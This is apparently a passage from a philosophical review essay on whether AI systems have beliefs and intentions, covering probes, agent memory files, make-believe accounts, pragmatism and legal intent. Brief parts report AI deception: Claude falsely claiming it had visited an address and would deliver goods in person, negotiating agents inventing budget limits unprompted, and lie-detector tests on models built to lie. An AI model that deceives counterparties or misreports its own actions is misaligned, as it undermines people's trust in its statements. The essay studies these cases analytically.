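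A third condition, from Fodor, is that the states interact roughly as everyday psychology predicts, so that the model reasons with them. One network was trained to add numbers in arithmetic that returns to zero after reaching a limit, like a clock. It first memorised the answers it had seen and failed on new sums. With more training, it developed a general method, placing the numbers around a circle and adding them by moving along it, and then lost what it had memorised. In another experiment, models were trained on sequences produced by a hidden process, and their internal states came to match the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to each stage the process might be in.

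That second result resembles the case of the machine that counted heads and tails, whose states fitted several interpretations equally well. But here the researchers knew which process had produced the data, and the match with that process was precise. That is a good reason to prefer their interpretation, though it depends on facts about the model's history as well as its internal workings.

The fourth condition is that relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In models trained only on text, the similarities among the states for colour words partly match the similarities people see among the colours. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that structure isn't enough to determine what a state represents, because different things can share a structure. The same problem arose with Dennett's thermostat, whose workings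 suited a room, a tank or a train.

The last condition is that the states got their function through a process of selection. A toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because such states helped its ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects states in a similar way, since it keeps whatever improves a model's predictions. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and training adjustments aren't.

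A more serious difficulty is what training selects for. A model improves by predicting text, so a state's function might be to track what people write rather than what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, since understanding physics helps in predicting a physics textbook. That is plausible for physics, but where most writers are wrong, the better prediction is their mistake. We can't determine from selection alone whether a state represents what is true or what is commonly believed.

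They also report that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often didn't learn that B is A, and that some models couldn't solve simple variations on a well-known logic puzzle. They accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the conditions to some degree, though they think language models satisfy them much better. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, because the states would also have to guide behaviour in a stable way, and a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt.

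### Agents that write down their beliefs in English

Some systems keep part of their inner state in a form that anyone can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss the agents that Park and colleagues created for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a file of English sentences, which begins with a description of the agent's job, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around, a program adds the agent's observations to the file. The language model scores the entries for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The conclusions and plans also go into the file.

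One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their suggestions. An interpretationist can point out that almost nothing connects these conversations except the goal. A representationalist can open the file and find the goal written down, whereas the chess program contained no written statement of the belief that it should get its queen out early.

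Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply a test from Fodor, which requires states that can be true or false (or satisfied or not), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. They argue that the sentences in the file pass this test, and remark of these agents that "their language of thought is English!"

The causal claim would be easy to test. If somebody changed the time of the party in the file from five o'clock to seven, the agent should start telling guests to come at seven and adjust its plans for the afternoon, without anyone editing those plans separately.

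Plain-text memory makes it easy to find candidates for beliefs, but whether a sentence in the file is a belief depends on what the language model does when it reads that sentence, and so on the states inside the model. It isn't enough that the sentence is in English or that the programmers call the file a memory. An agent's file might contain the sentence "The party is at seven" while the agent keeps telling people it is at five, perhaps because the model gives more weight to an older entry. We would then attribute to the agent the belief that the party is at five, despite the file.

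### Whether looking inside escapes interpretation

Friedman and Duede argue that this is true of every inner state. Researchers list what beliefs do, search the model for something that does those things, and call what they find a belief. Friedman and Duede think probes are too imprecise to rule out other states that do nearly the same things.

Their main example is acceptance, which can guide behaviour without belief. Acceptances can also be about any subject and have to cohere to some extent, so a state could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be an acceptance. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the situation. A belief should respond to evidence but stay the same when only the stakes change. To know which a model has, we would have to observe it under different evidence and stakes.

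They find a parallel in research on weakly electric fish, which produce electric fields to sense their surroundings and adjust them to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish and that prey produces narrow, local ones. They then tried local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would not have known to look for without understanding what the fish were doing.

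People can agree about every number in the rhyming model and still disagree about whether it has an intention. When the model has settled on one rhyming word, a rejected alternative can continue to influence how it completes the line. The philosopher Williams thinks this counts against calling the state an intention, because an intention should settle the matter. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available.

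The search for truth also involves interpretation from the start. Herrmann and Levinstein compare their accuracy condition to the principle of charity, the assumption that a stranger whose language we don't know is mostly right about obvious things, like whether it is raining. Without an assumption like this, they couldn't tell which of a model's states to call "true" and which "false". Cooney also needed to know what the lying models believed before testing the detectors, and found out from the models' written reasoning and performance on other tasks.

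Friedman and Duede are right that looking inside a model doesn't replace interpretation, but behaviour isn't the only evidence, because findings about a model's internals can count against an interpretation. Researchers were free to label Othello discs as black and white, but linear probes worked far better with "mine" and "yours". Inner evidence can also make behavioural evidence easier to interpret. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and a reliable probe indicates that it represents the files as having a backup. The user then mentions that a mistake would be disastrous, and the agent stops to check. This behaviour fits two explanations, which the probe can help distinguish. If the probe's reading hasn't changed, the agent is probably being careful about something it still represents as true. If the reading has changed, the mention of danger has altered the representation itself,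 which looks more like acceptance.

This experiment needs a probe that researchers have already tested against behaviour in many situations, including ones with different stakes. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for such a probe would be a research project in its own right. They are right about how far the field has to go, but this isn't an objection in principle. Doctors once had to rely on patients' symptoms to learn what a broken bone looks like on an X-ray, and can now use X-rays to find fractures that cause no symptoms.

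### What a complete account of the mechanism would do

If researchers could eventually explain everything a language model does by following its calculations, they would no longer need to attribute beliefs to it to predict its behavior. As with the Martian, this would not show that it had no beliefs. But the details of their explanation could still confirm some attributions, replace others and leave others unchanged.

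The network that learned to add suggests how this might go. Early in its training, somebody might have seen it get every practice sum right and said that it knew how to add. The mechanism showed that it had memorised those sums, which explained why it failed on new ones. Later, the mechanism confirmed that it was really adding. It adds by moving around the circle, so describing the circle is consistent with saying that it adds.

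An account of the mechanism replaces an attribution when the two lead to different predictions and the account's are right. For example, "this state marks the sentence as having no negation" replaced "this state marks the sentence as true" because the new description predicted what the probe would report for new sentences. In Othello, the discovery of local rules is compatible with the claim that the model tracks the board, but it is evidence against the further claim that the model does so by applying the rules of the game as a person would.

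Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The chatbot reminds her to prepare on Wednesday, tells a colleague the new day and stops suggesting Thursday for lunch. A complete account of the chatbot's internal workings might reveal one state that represents the new day and causes all three behaviors. A representationalist would take this as confirmation that the chatbot believes the meeting is on Thursday. The account might instead reveal three separate states that happen to agree, so that when the meeting moves again, the chatbot sometimes corrects the reminder but not its lunch suggestions. Even an interpretationist should then attribute less to the chatbot, because anyone who attributed the belief to it would predict that all three behaviors change together.

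The account might also show that the chatbot will reliably change all three, although nothing inside it specifically represents the day of the meeting. As with Sally the robot, an interpretationist would keep the attribution and a strict representationalist would withdraw it, even if they agreed about how the chatbot works and what it will do.

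## Practical reasons for attributing mental states to robots, chatbots and software

Most people who talk about what a machine wants have no theory of belief and can't see how the machine works. They want to know what it will do next, get a useful answer from it, or find out who is to blame for what it did. These are good reasons to talk about its beliefs and desires, but they may not be reasons to think it has any. That depends partly on whether talking this way would be just as useful if it had none.

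### The vacuum cleaner and the self-driving car

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on as it turns towards the kitchen. Its owner concludes that the robot wants to recharge and that it believes its docking station is in the kitchen. She remembers leaving a bin in front of the station and moves it so the robot can dock.

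Moving the bin would have been just as useful if the robot had no desires and merely followed a rule that sends it to the station when its battery is low. But it would have been pointless if the robot had been going to the kitchen to clean the floor. The owner's practical reason for attributing a desire to the robot therefore depends on correctly predicting where it will go, and she needs evidence for that prediction.

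To predict what a system will do from its beliefs and desires, we must also assume that it will act rationally on them. Datteri describes a pedestrian crossing the road as a self-driving car approaches. She may think that the car wants not to hurt her, but she should keep walking only if she also expects it to act sensibly on that desire. She might believe that only people are rational, and that a car could want to stop and still fail to. She needs much better evidence before she acts than the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner does, because she may be killed if she is wrong, while the owner would only have moved a bin for nothing.

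Datteri complains that experiments on how people see robots usually leave out this assumption of rationality. Participants typically look at pictures of a robot doing something and choose between a description that mentions its mental states and one that doesn't. If a participant chooses "the robot wants the ball", the researchers still don't know whether she expects it to act rationally to get the ball.

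We can also assume that a system is rational without attributing mental states to it. Datteri discusses rational analysis, a method developed by the psychologist John Anderson. A researcher specifies a system's goal, describes the surroundings it can detect, allows for its limited computing power, and works out which behaviour would serve the goal best. In this sense a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room warm without wanting to. The owner of the vacuum cleaner could have used the same method to decide to move the bin, so the benefit doesn't require any claim about what the robot believes. An interpretationist might reply that if the method worked in enough different situations, the robot would have beliefs and desires even if the owner didn't call them that.

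### Whether our readiness to attribute minds is evidence

People attribute aims to things very easily. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical shapes. Viewers described the shapes as if they had desires and intentions, though nobody thinks these descriptions are evidence that the shapes had any.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes two surveys about chatbots, though both asked about consciousness rather than belief. In one, Colombatto and Fleming introduced people to the idea of consciousness and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two-thirds gave an answer above zero, but that would include anyone who answered "1%" and so was almost certain that it had none. The other survey had more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries, and about a third reported that they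 had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. They seemed to be impressed more by behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question than by simple expressions of sympathy.

These answers are evidence about chatbots only if people are more likely to give them when a chatbot has a mind than when it doesn't. The film of shapes suggests that people will attribute minds to almost anything that moves or talks in the right way. Companies also design chatbots to seem human, so the attributions may reflect the design more than any mind behind it. The larger survey found that Arabic speakers were much more sceptical about machine consciousness and southern Europeans more open to it. Unless chatbots behave very differently in different languages, this variation comes from differences between the people who use them.

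Behaviour that impresses people may still be evidence of mental states. If a chatbot's unprompted questions show that it has noticed a gap in what the user told it and is trying to fill that gap, we have some reason to attribute an aim to the chatbot. To assess this evidence, we should study the questions under varied conditions instead of counting how many people they impressed.

Surveys also make it hard to tell what people mean. As Datteri points out, on Dennett's account we can treat a robot as if it had beliefs without believing that it has them. Suppose a woman says that her kitchen robot thinks a tomato is an apple. She may mean this literally. She may be an engineer who means only that the robot's object detector has output "apple". She may be making up a story about the robot for her son. Or she may have no opinion about the robot's mind, and assume it has this belief only to predict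 that it will put the tomato in the fruit bowl. A questionnaire would record the same answer in all four cases.

Researchers sometimes say that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking any view on whether those states exist. This is true if attributing a belief means mentioning it or assuming it for the moment, but not if it means thinking that the robot has the belief. Suppose a woman says her robot believes that tomatoes are fruit. She will look in the fruit bowl for a tomato the robot has put away whether or not she thinks it has that belief, so the difference hardly affects her predictions. But it may affect how she treats the robot. If she means what she says, she is more likely to apologise for correcting it or to trust it with something important.

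### When shorthand stops being harmless

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan argues that much of our talk about the minds of machines is shorthand. We say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that a phone thinks we're in the car park, because we neither know nor care about the details of how they work. This is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. Shanahan thinks people can talk about language models in the same way, as long as everyone understands that it's shorthand. Such talk is useful because it's brief, whether or not the attribution is true.

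However, taking the shorthand seriously can get better results from language models. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped in the tower-building tests by Everitt and colleagues, and Shanahan mentions that models reason better when users tell them to "think step by step". Encouraging a chatbot to try harder can work even if the user is mistaken about its mind. Shanahan says such discoveries make the temptation to see models as human-like almost overwhelming.

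The shorthand does harm when people draw further conclusions from it. In one of Shanahan's examples, Alice asks her friend Bob, and then a simple question-answering system called BOT, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi, and she can reasonably remark that they both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking and why, and he could look at a map or argue with someone who disagreed. BOT can do none of this, so Alice would be trusting it too much if she assumed that it would check a doubtful answer before giving it. Many current chatbots can search the web, so that assumption is safer than it was in 2022, but it is still unreliable.

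Shanahan also explains in a footnote that asking whether a system "really" knows something means asking whether we would still want to use the word once we had learned more about the system, and that this doesn't presuppose a hidden fact. What we learn about the system is evidence, but what we then want to call it may depend on what we use the word for, which is a matter of convenience.

A year later, Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains that, on their view, we can predict a chatbot from its character's beliefs and goals, much as we follow a character in a novel, without taking the character for a real person. Shanahan and colleagues avoided strong claims about whether anything behind the role has a mind. The approach deals better than shorthand with what chatbots write about themselves. For example, Anthropic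 had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claude wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. Someone who treated these claims as part of a role would not expect Claude to make the delivery.

*Three frameworks* objects that users struggle to keep this distance. Readers of a novel easily remember that its characters don't exist, but companies design companion apps such as Replika to make users forget this, through emotional language and features that build a relationship. The paper mentions cases of psychosis, suicide and attempted murder in which the user's belief that the chatbot had a mind often triggered or worsened the crisis. Users' literal belief that a companion app has a mind may make it both comforting and dangerous.

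The paper also discusses why predictions based on the role come true. In a novel, the author's mind explains why the characters behave like people. A chatbot's training on human writing might explain its behavior in a similar way, without any mind in the machine. The paper compares this to a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result usually makes sense although nobody planned it. According to the paper, this comparison suits early language models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants, which keep a steady character while searching the web and working with images. Treating a chatbot as a role is useful whichever explanation is right, but whether the successful predictions are evidence of a mind depends on the explanation.

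### Chatbots as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that the text a chatbot produces is literally meaningless, and that people usually understand it by playing a game of make-believe. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger on stage even if its grower never intended it to. Similarly, a chatbot's text can serve as the words of a fictional character.

Mallory reinterprets a well-known story about the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, yet soon after she started using it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Mallory replies that if the secretary had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form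 of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. It's more plausible that she was playing along and didn't want a colleague reading about her private life. This is a good reply, though Mallory admits to not having been there, unlike Weizenbaum.

Mallory argues more generally that if people aren't engaged in make-believe with chatbots, humanity must be suffering from mass delusion. This leaves out people who assume a chatbot has beliefs just to get something done, and people who think it has beliefs and happen to be right. Many of the survey respondents who said they had believed their chatbot was conscious were presumably not pretending either. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and claims only that delusion is not the norm.

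People can learn facts from make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot asks us to imagine a boot to tell us where a real town is. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way. We pretend to ask a question and pretend that the calculator answers it, and we can trust the result because it is reliably correct. Somebody who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. They couldn't have learned it by asking a spirit through a Ouija board, although the pretence would be much the same.

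Siri is worth consulting because its answers are reliable, not because users pretend it has a mind, and users need evidence of that reliability. A chatbot that plays a wise old doctor may give dangerous advice, so the character's wisdom is no reason to trust it. But even evidence that a system's answers are reliable isn't yet evidence that it has beliefs, since a calculator's answers are reliable too.

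People playing make-believe can also predict accurately what the characters will do. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game between two people, Roberta and Callum, in which Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Roberta can usually predict what Callum will make Cadenza do, because they share roughly the same idea of the bard. Callum can surprise her within limits, and they then both revise that idea. Roberta's success is evidence that something is producing the bard's behaviour in an orderly way, in this case Callum, who has a mind, but it is not evidence that Cadenza exists. People can enjoy talking to a chatbot without settling whether it is more like Cadenza or like Callum.

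### Belief with an asterisk

Another proposal is to add an asterisk to the word "belief" when applying it to a machine. On this proposal, a language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on this to answer other questions, rarely denies it, and draws the obvious conclusions. The asterisk signals that the model may lack the conscious side of human belief, such as the surprise people feel when they open the fridge and find that the beer is gone.

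Beliefs*, like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, are useful to attribute whether or not they are real beliefs. GPT-4 seemed to believe* that Paris was the capital of France. It disagreed when a user suggested Nice, and it used the correct answer to recommend other destinations to someone who wanted to avoid the capital. But it had no settled belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Suppose that several robots run on the same model but only one has scanned the room behind a closed door. Their owner will want a quick way to say which robot knows* what is in there. If she sends the wrong one, it may bump into the furniture, so even "knows*" is useful only if it fits what the robots do.

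The asterisk is lost in speech, and the proposal comes with a prediction that people will mostly not bother with it. They will get used to saying that models believe things, and in this way we will "decide" that models have beliefs. If so, the word will have a broader meaning, but nobody will have discovered anything new about the models. The danger is that some people will still understand the word in its old sense and conclude that chatbots are conscious.

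### The pragmatist's reply

The asterisk implies that there is more to human belief than its usefulness in prediction and explanation. Pragmatists think this assumption is the mistake behind the whole debate. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) describe a man running towards a bus stop. We attribute to him a desire to catch the bus and predict that he will wave to the driver, though we never observe the desire. In their view, which draws on Dennett and the philosopher Richard Rorty, mental terms help communities achieve their goals, and "that is all the justification we need to use them". If this is enough to justify attributing a desire to the man, we shouldn't demand more for a language model.

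Van Dijk and colleagues apply this to Searle's best-known thought experiment, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle thinks no real understanding takes place. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that if a Chinese speaker took that person's place, nobody outside the room would notice a difference. They conclude that people who deny that a machine really understands are making a claim about something they can't observe.

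van Dijk and colleagues are right that we don't ask for proof of an inner state before saying that a man wants to catch a bus. But researchers who study language models aren't confined to what an outsider can observe. They have read a model's representation of an Othello board and changed it, and the model's moves changed as a result. Nor would anyone refuse to look inside Searle's room if they could open the door.

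According to van Dijk and colleagues, attributing mental states to a model helps users phrase requests, explain its errors and judge how reliable its output is. A pragmatist can cite these benefits to justify the attribution, but each depends on the attribution matching how the model behaves. If a chatbot were wrong about drug doses as often when it "felt sure" as when it "had doubts", a nurse would gain nothing by attributing confidence to it, and might harm a patient.

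They also mention, without recommending them, chatbots that act as virtual friends or imitate people who have died, which may console their users. A widower might be comforted by the thought that a chatbot trained on his wife's letters misses him, and as long as he believes it, the thought will comfort him even if it is false. If usefulness were enough to justify an attribution, his comfort would justify this one. But we don't accept that kind of justification when people are involved, as in the case of the parent who had good practical reasons to believe the story about the incense. Pragmatists therefore have to explain why predicting behaviour justifies an attribution and comfort doesn't. The obvious explanation is that correct predictions are a sign that the attribution is true.

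van Dijk and colleagues partly anticipate this by allowing different communities to have different standards. Scientists may reject an attribution that works well in everyday life because it doesn't fit their other theories or isn't simple or general enough. They call these values pragmatic too, since the world need not be simple just because our theories are. That is true, but simplicity can also be evidence, as it was in the example of the lamp.

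### Intent in law

Courts have to decide who pays for what an AI system has done, even while philosophers disagree about belief. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can do this because intent is a legal tool for allocating responsibility, and the law has never treated it as a simple report of what is in someone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had only been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or adding together what several employees knew.

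American statutes already recognise contracts that software makes without human review. Suppose a company authorises an AI agent to buy office chairs and the agent agrees to a price the company later regrets. Gervais and Nay think there is a strong case for holding the company to the deal, just as if a human employee had made it. The seller can then rely on the agreement even if the agent has no intentions. The agent acquires no rights or duties, and responsibility stays with the people and companies that built, deployed or used it.

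Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments to test whether AI agents behave in ways that courts usually treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a working server with a login system despite missing software, denied permissions and other faults. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault occurred at once, apparently because it then abandoned its approach and tried something entirely different, such as another programming language. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. The agents bluffed by inventing budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to.

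As with the coding agents, persistence in a goal that came from the instructions is only weak evidence of desire. The bluffing is more interesting, since the agents chose it themselves as a means to an end. But they had learned from human writing, in which negotiators often bluff, so they may have been imitating that. An AI coding agent also designed and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction, so a court should want someone else to repeat them.

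In law, predicting what the agents will do may matter more than explaining why they do it. A company that knows its negotiating agents tend to invent budget limits can't plausibly call the next invented limit an accident. Such knowledge matters especially in criminal law, where recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay would not punish the AI system itself, because it can't be a proper object of blame, but would ask whether the people who deployed it knew what it was likely to do. To answer that, a court needs evidence of how predictable the system was, but it doesn't need to decide whether the system had a mind.

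Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Two of them, how independently the system acts and how persistently it pursues a goal, could also be evidence that it has aims. The others are whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. These three are reasons for holding someone responsible, but they provide little evidence of the system's intentions. A tutoring program doesn't become more purposeful because its users are children or because its makers don't understand it. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically", and they allow the same conduct to count as intentional in a negligence or product case but not in a criminal one.

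The law may not need to attribute intent to AI systems. Gervais and Nay compare these systems with animals. If a dog that its owner knows to be dangerous bites someone, the owner can be liable without any court deciding what the dog intended. They think this supports their view because it shows that the law can deal with purposeful behaviour without making the animal a legal person. But it also suggests that courts could hold companies responsible for their AI systems without attributing intent to the systems. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, treat AI programs as risky agents that have no intentions.

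Courts may do harm if they take literally the legal fiction that a system has mental states. A company could blame an injury on its system's independent choices, and the people who decided to release the system might escape responsibility. Calling the system a mere tool can have the same result if the company then argues that the user caused the injury.

*Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case that Gervais and Nay discuss, began after a fourteen-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to a chatbot took his own life. The lawsuit claimed that the company had released a product that posed a foreseeable danger to vulnerable users, without adequate safeguards. It didn't claim that the chatbot meant to harm him. At an early stage, the court refused to treat the dispute as purely about free speech, and the chatbot's lack of consciousness didn't settle the matter. The lawyers had to address whether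 the company should have foreseen that a child might come to depend on the chatbot as though it cared, but they didn't have to establish whether it actually cared about the boy.
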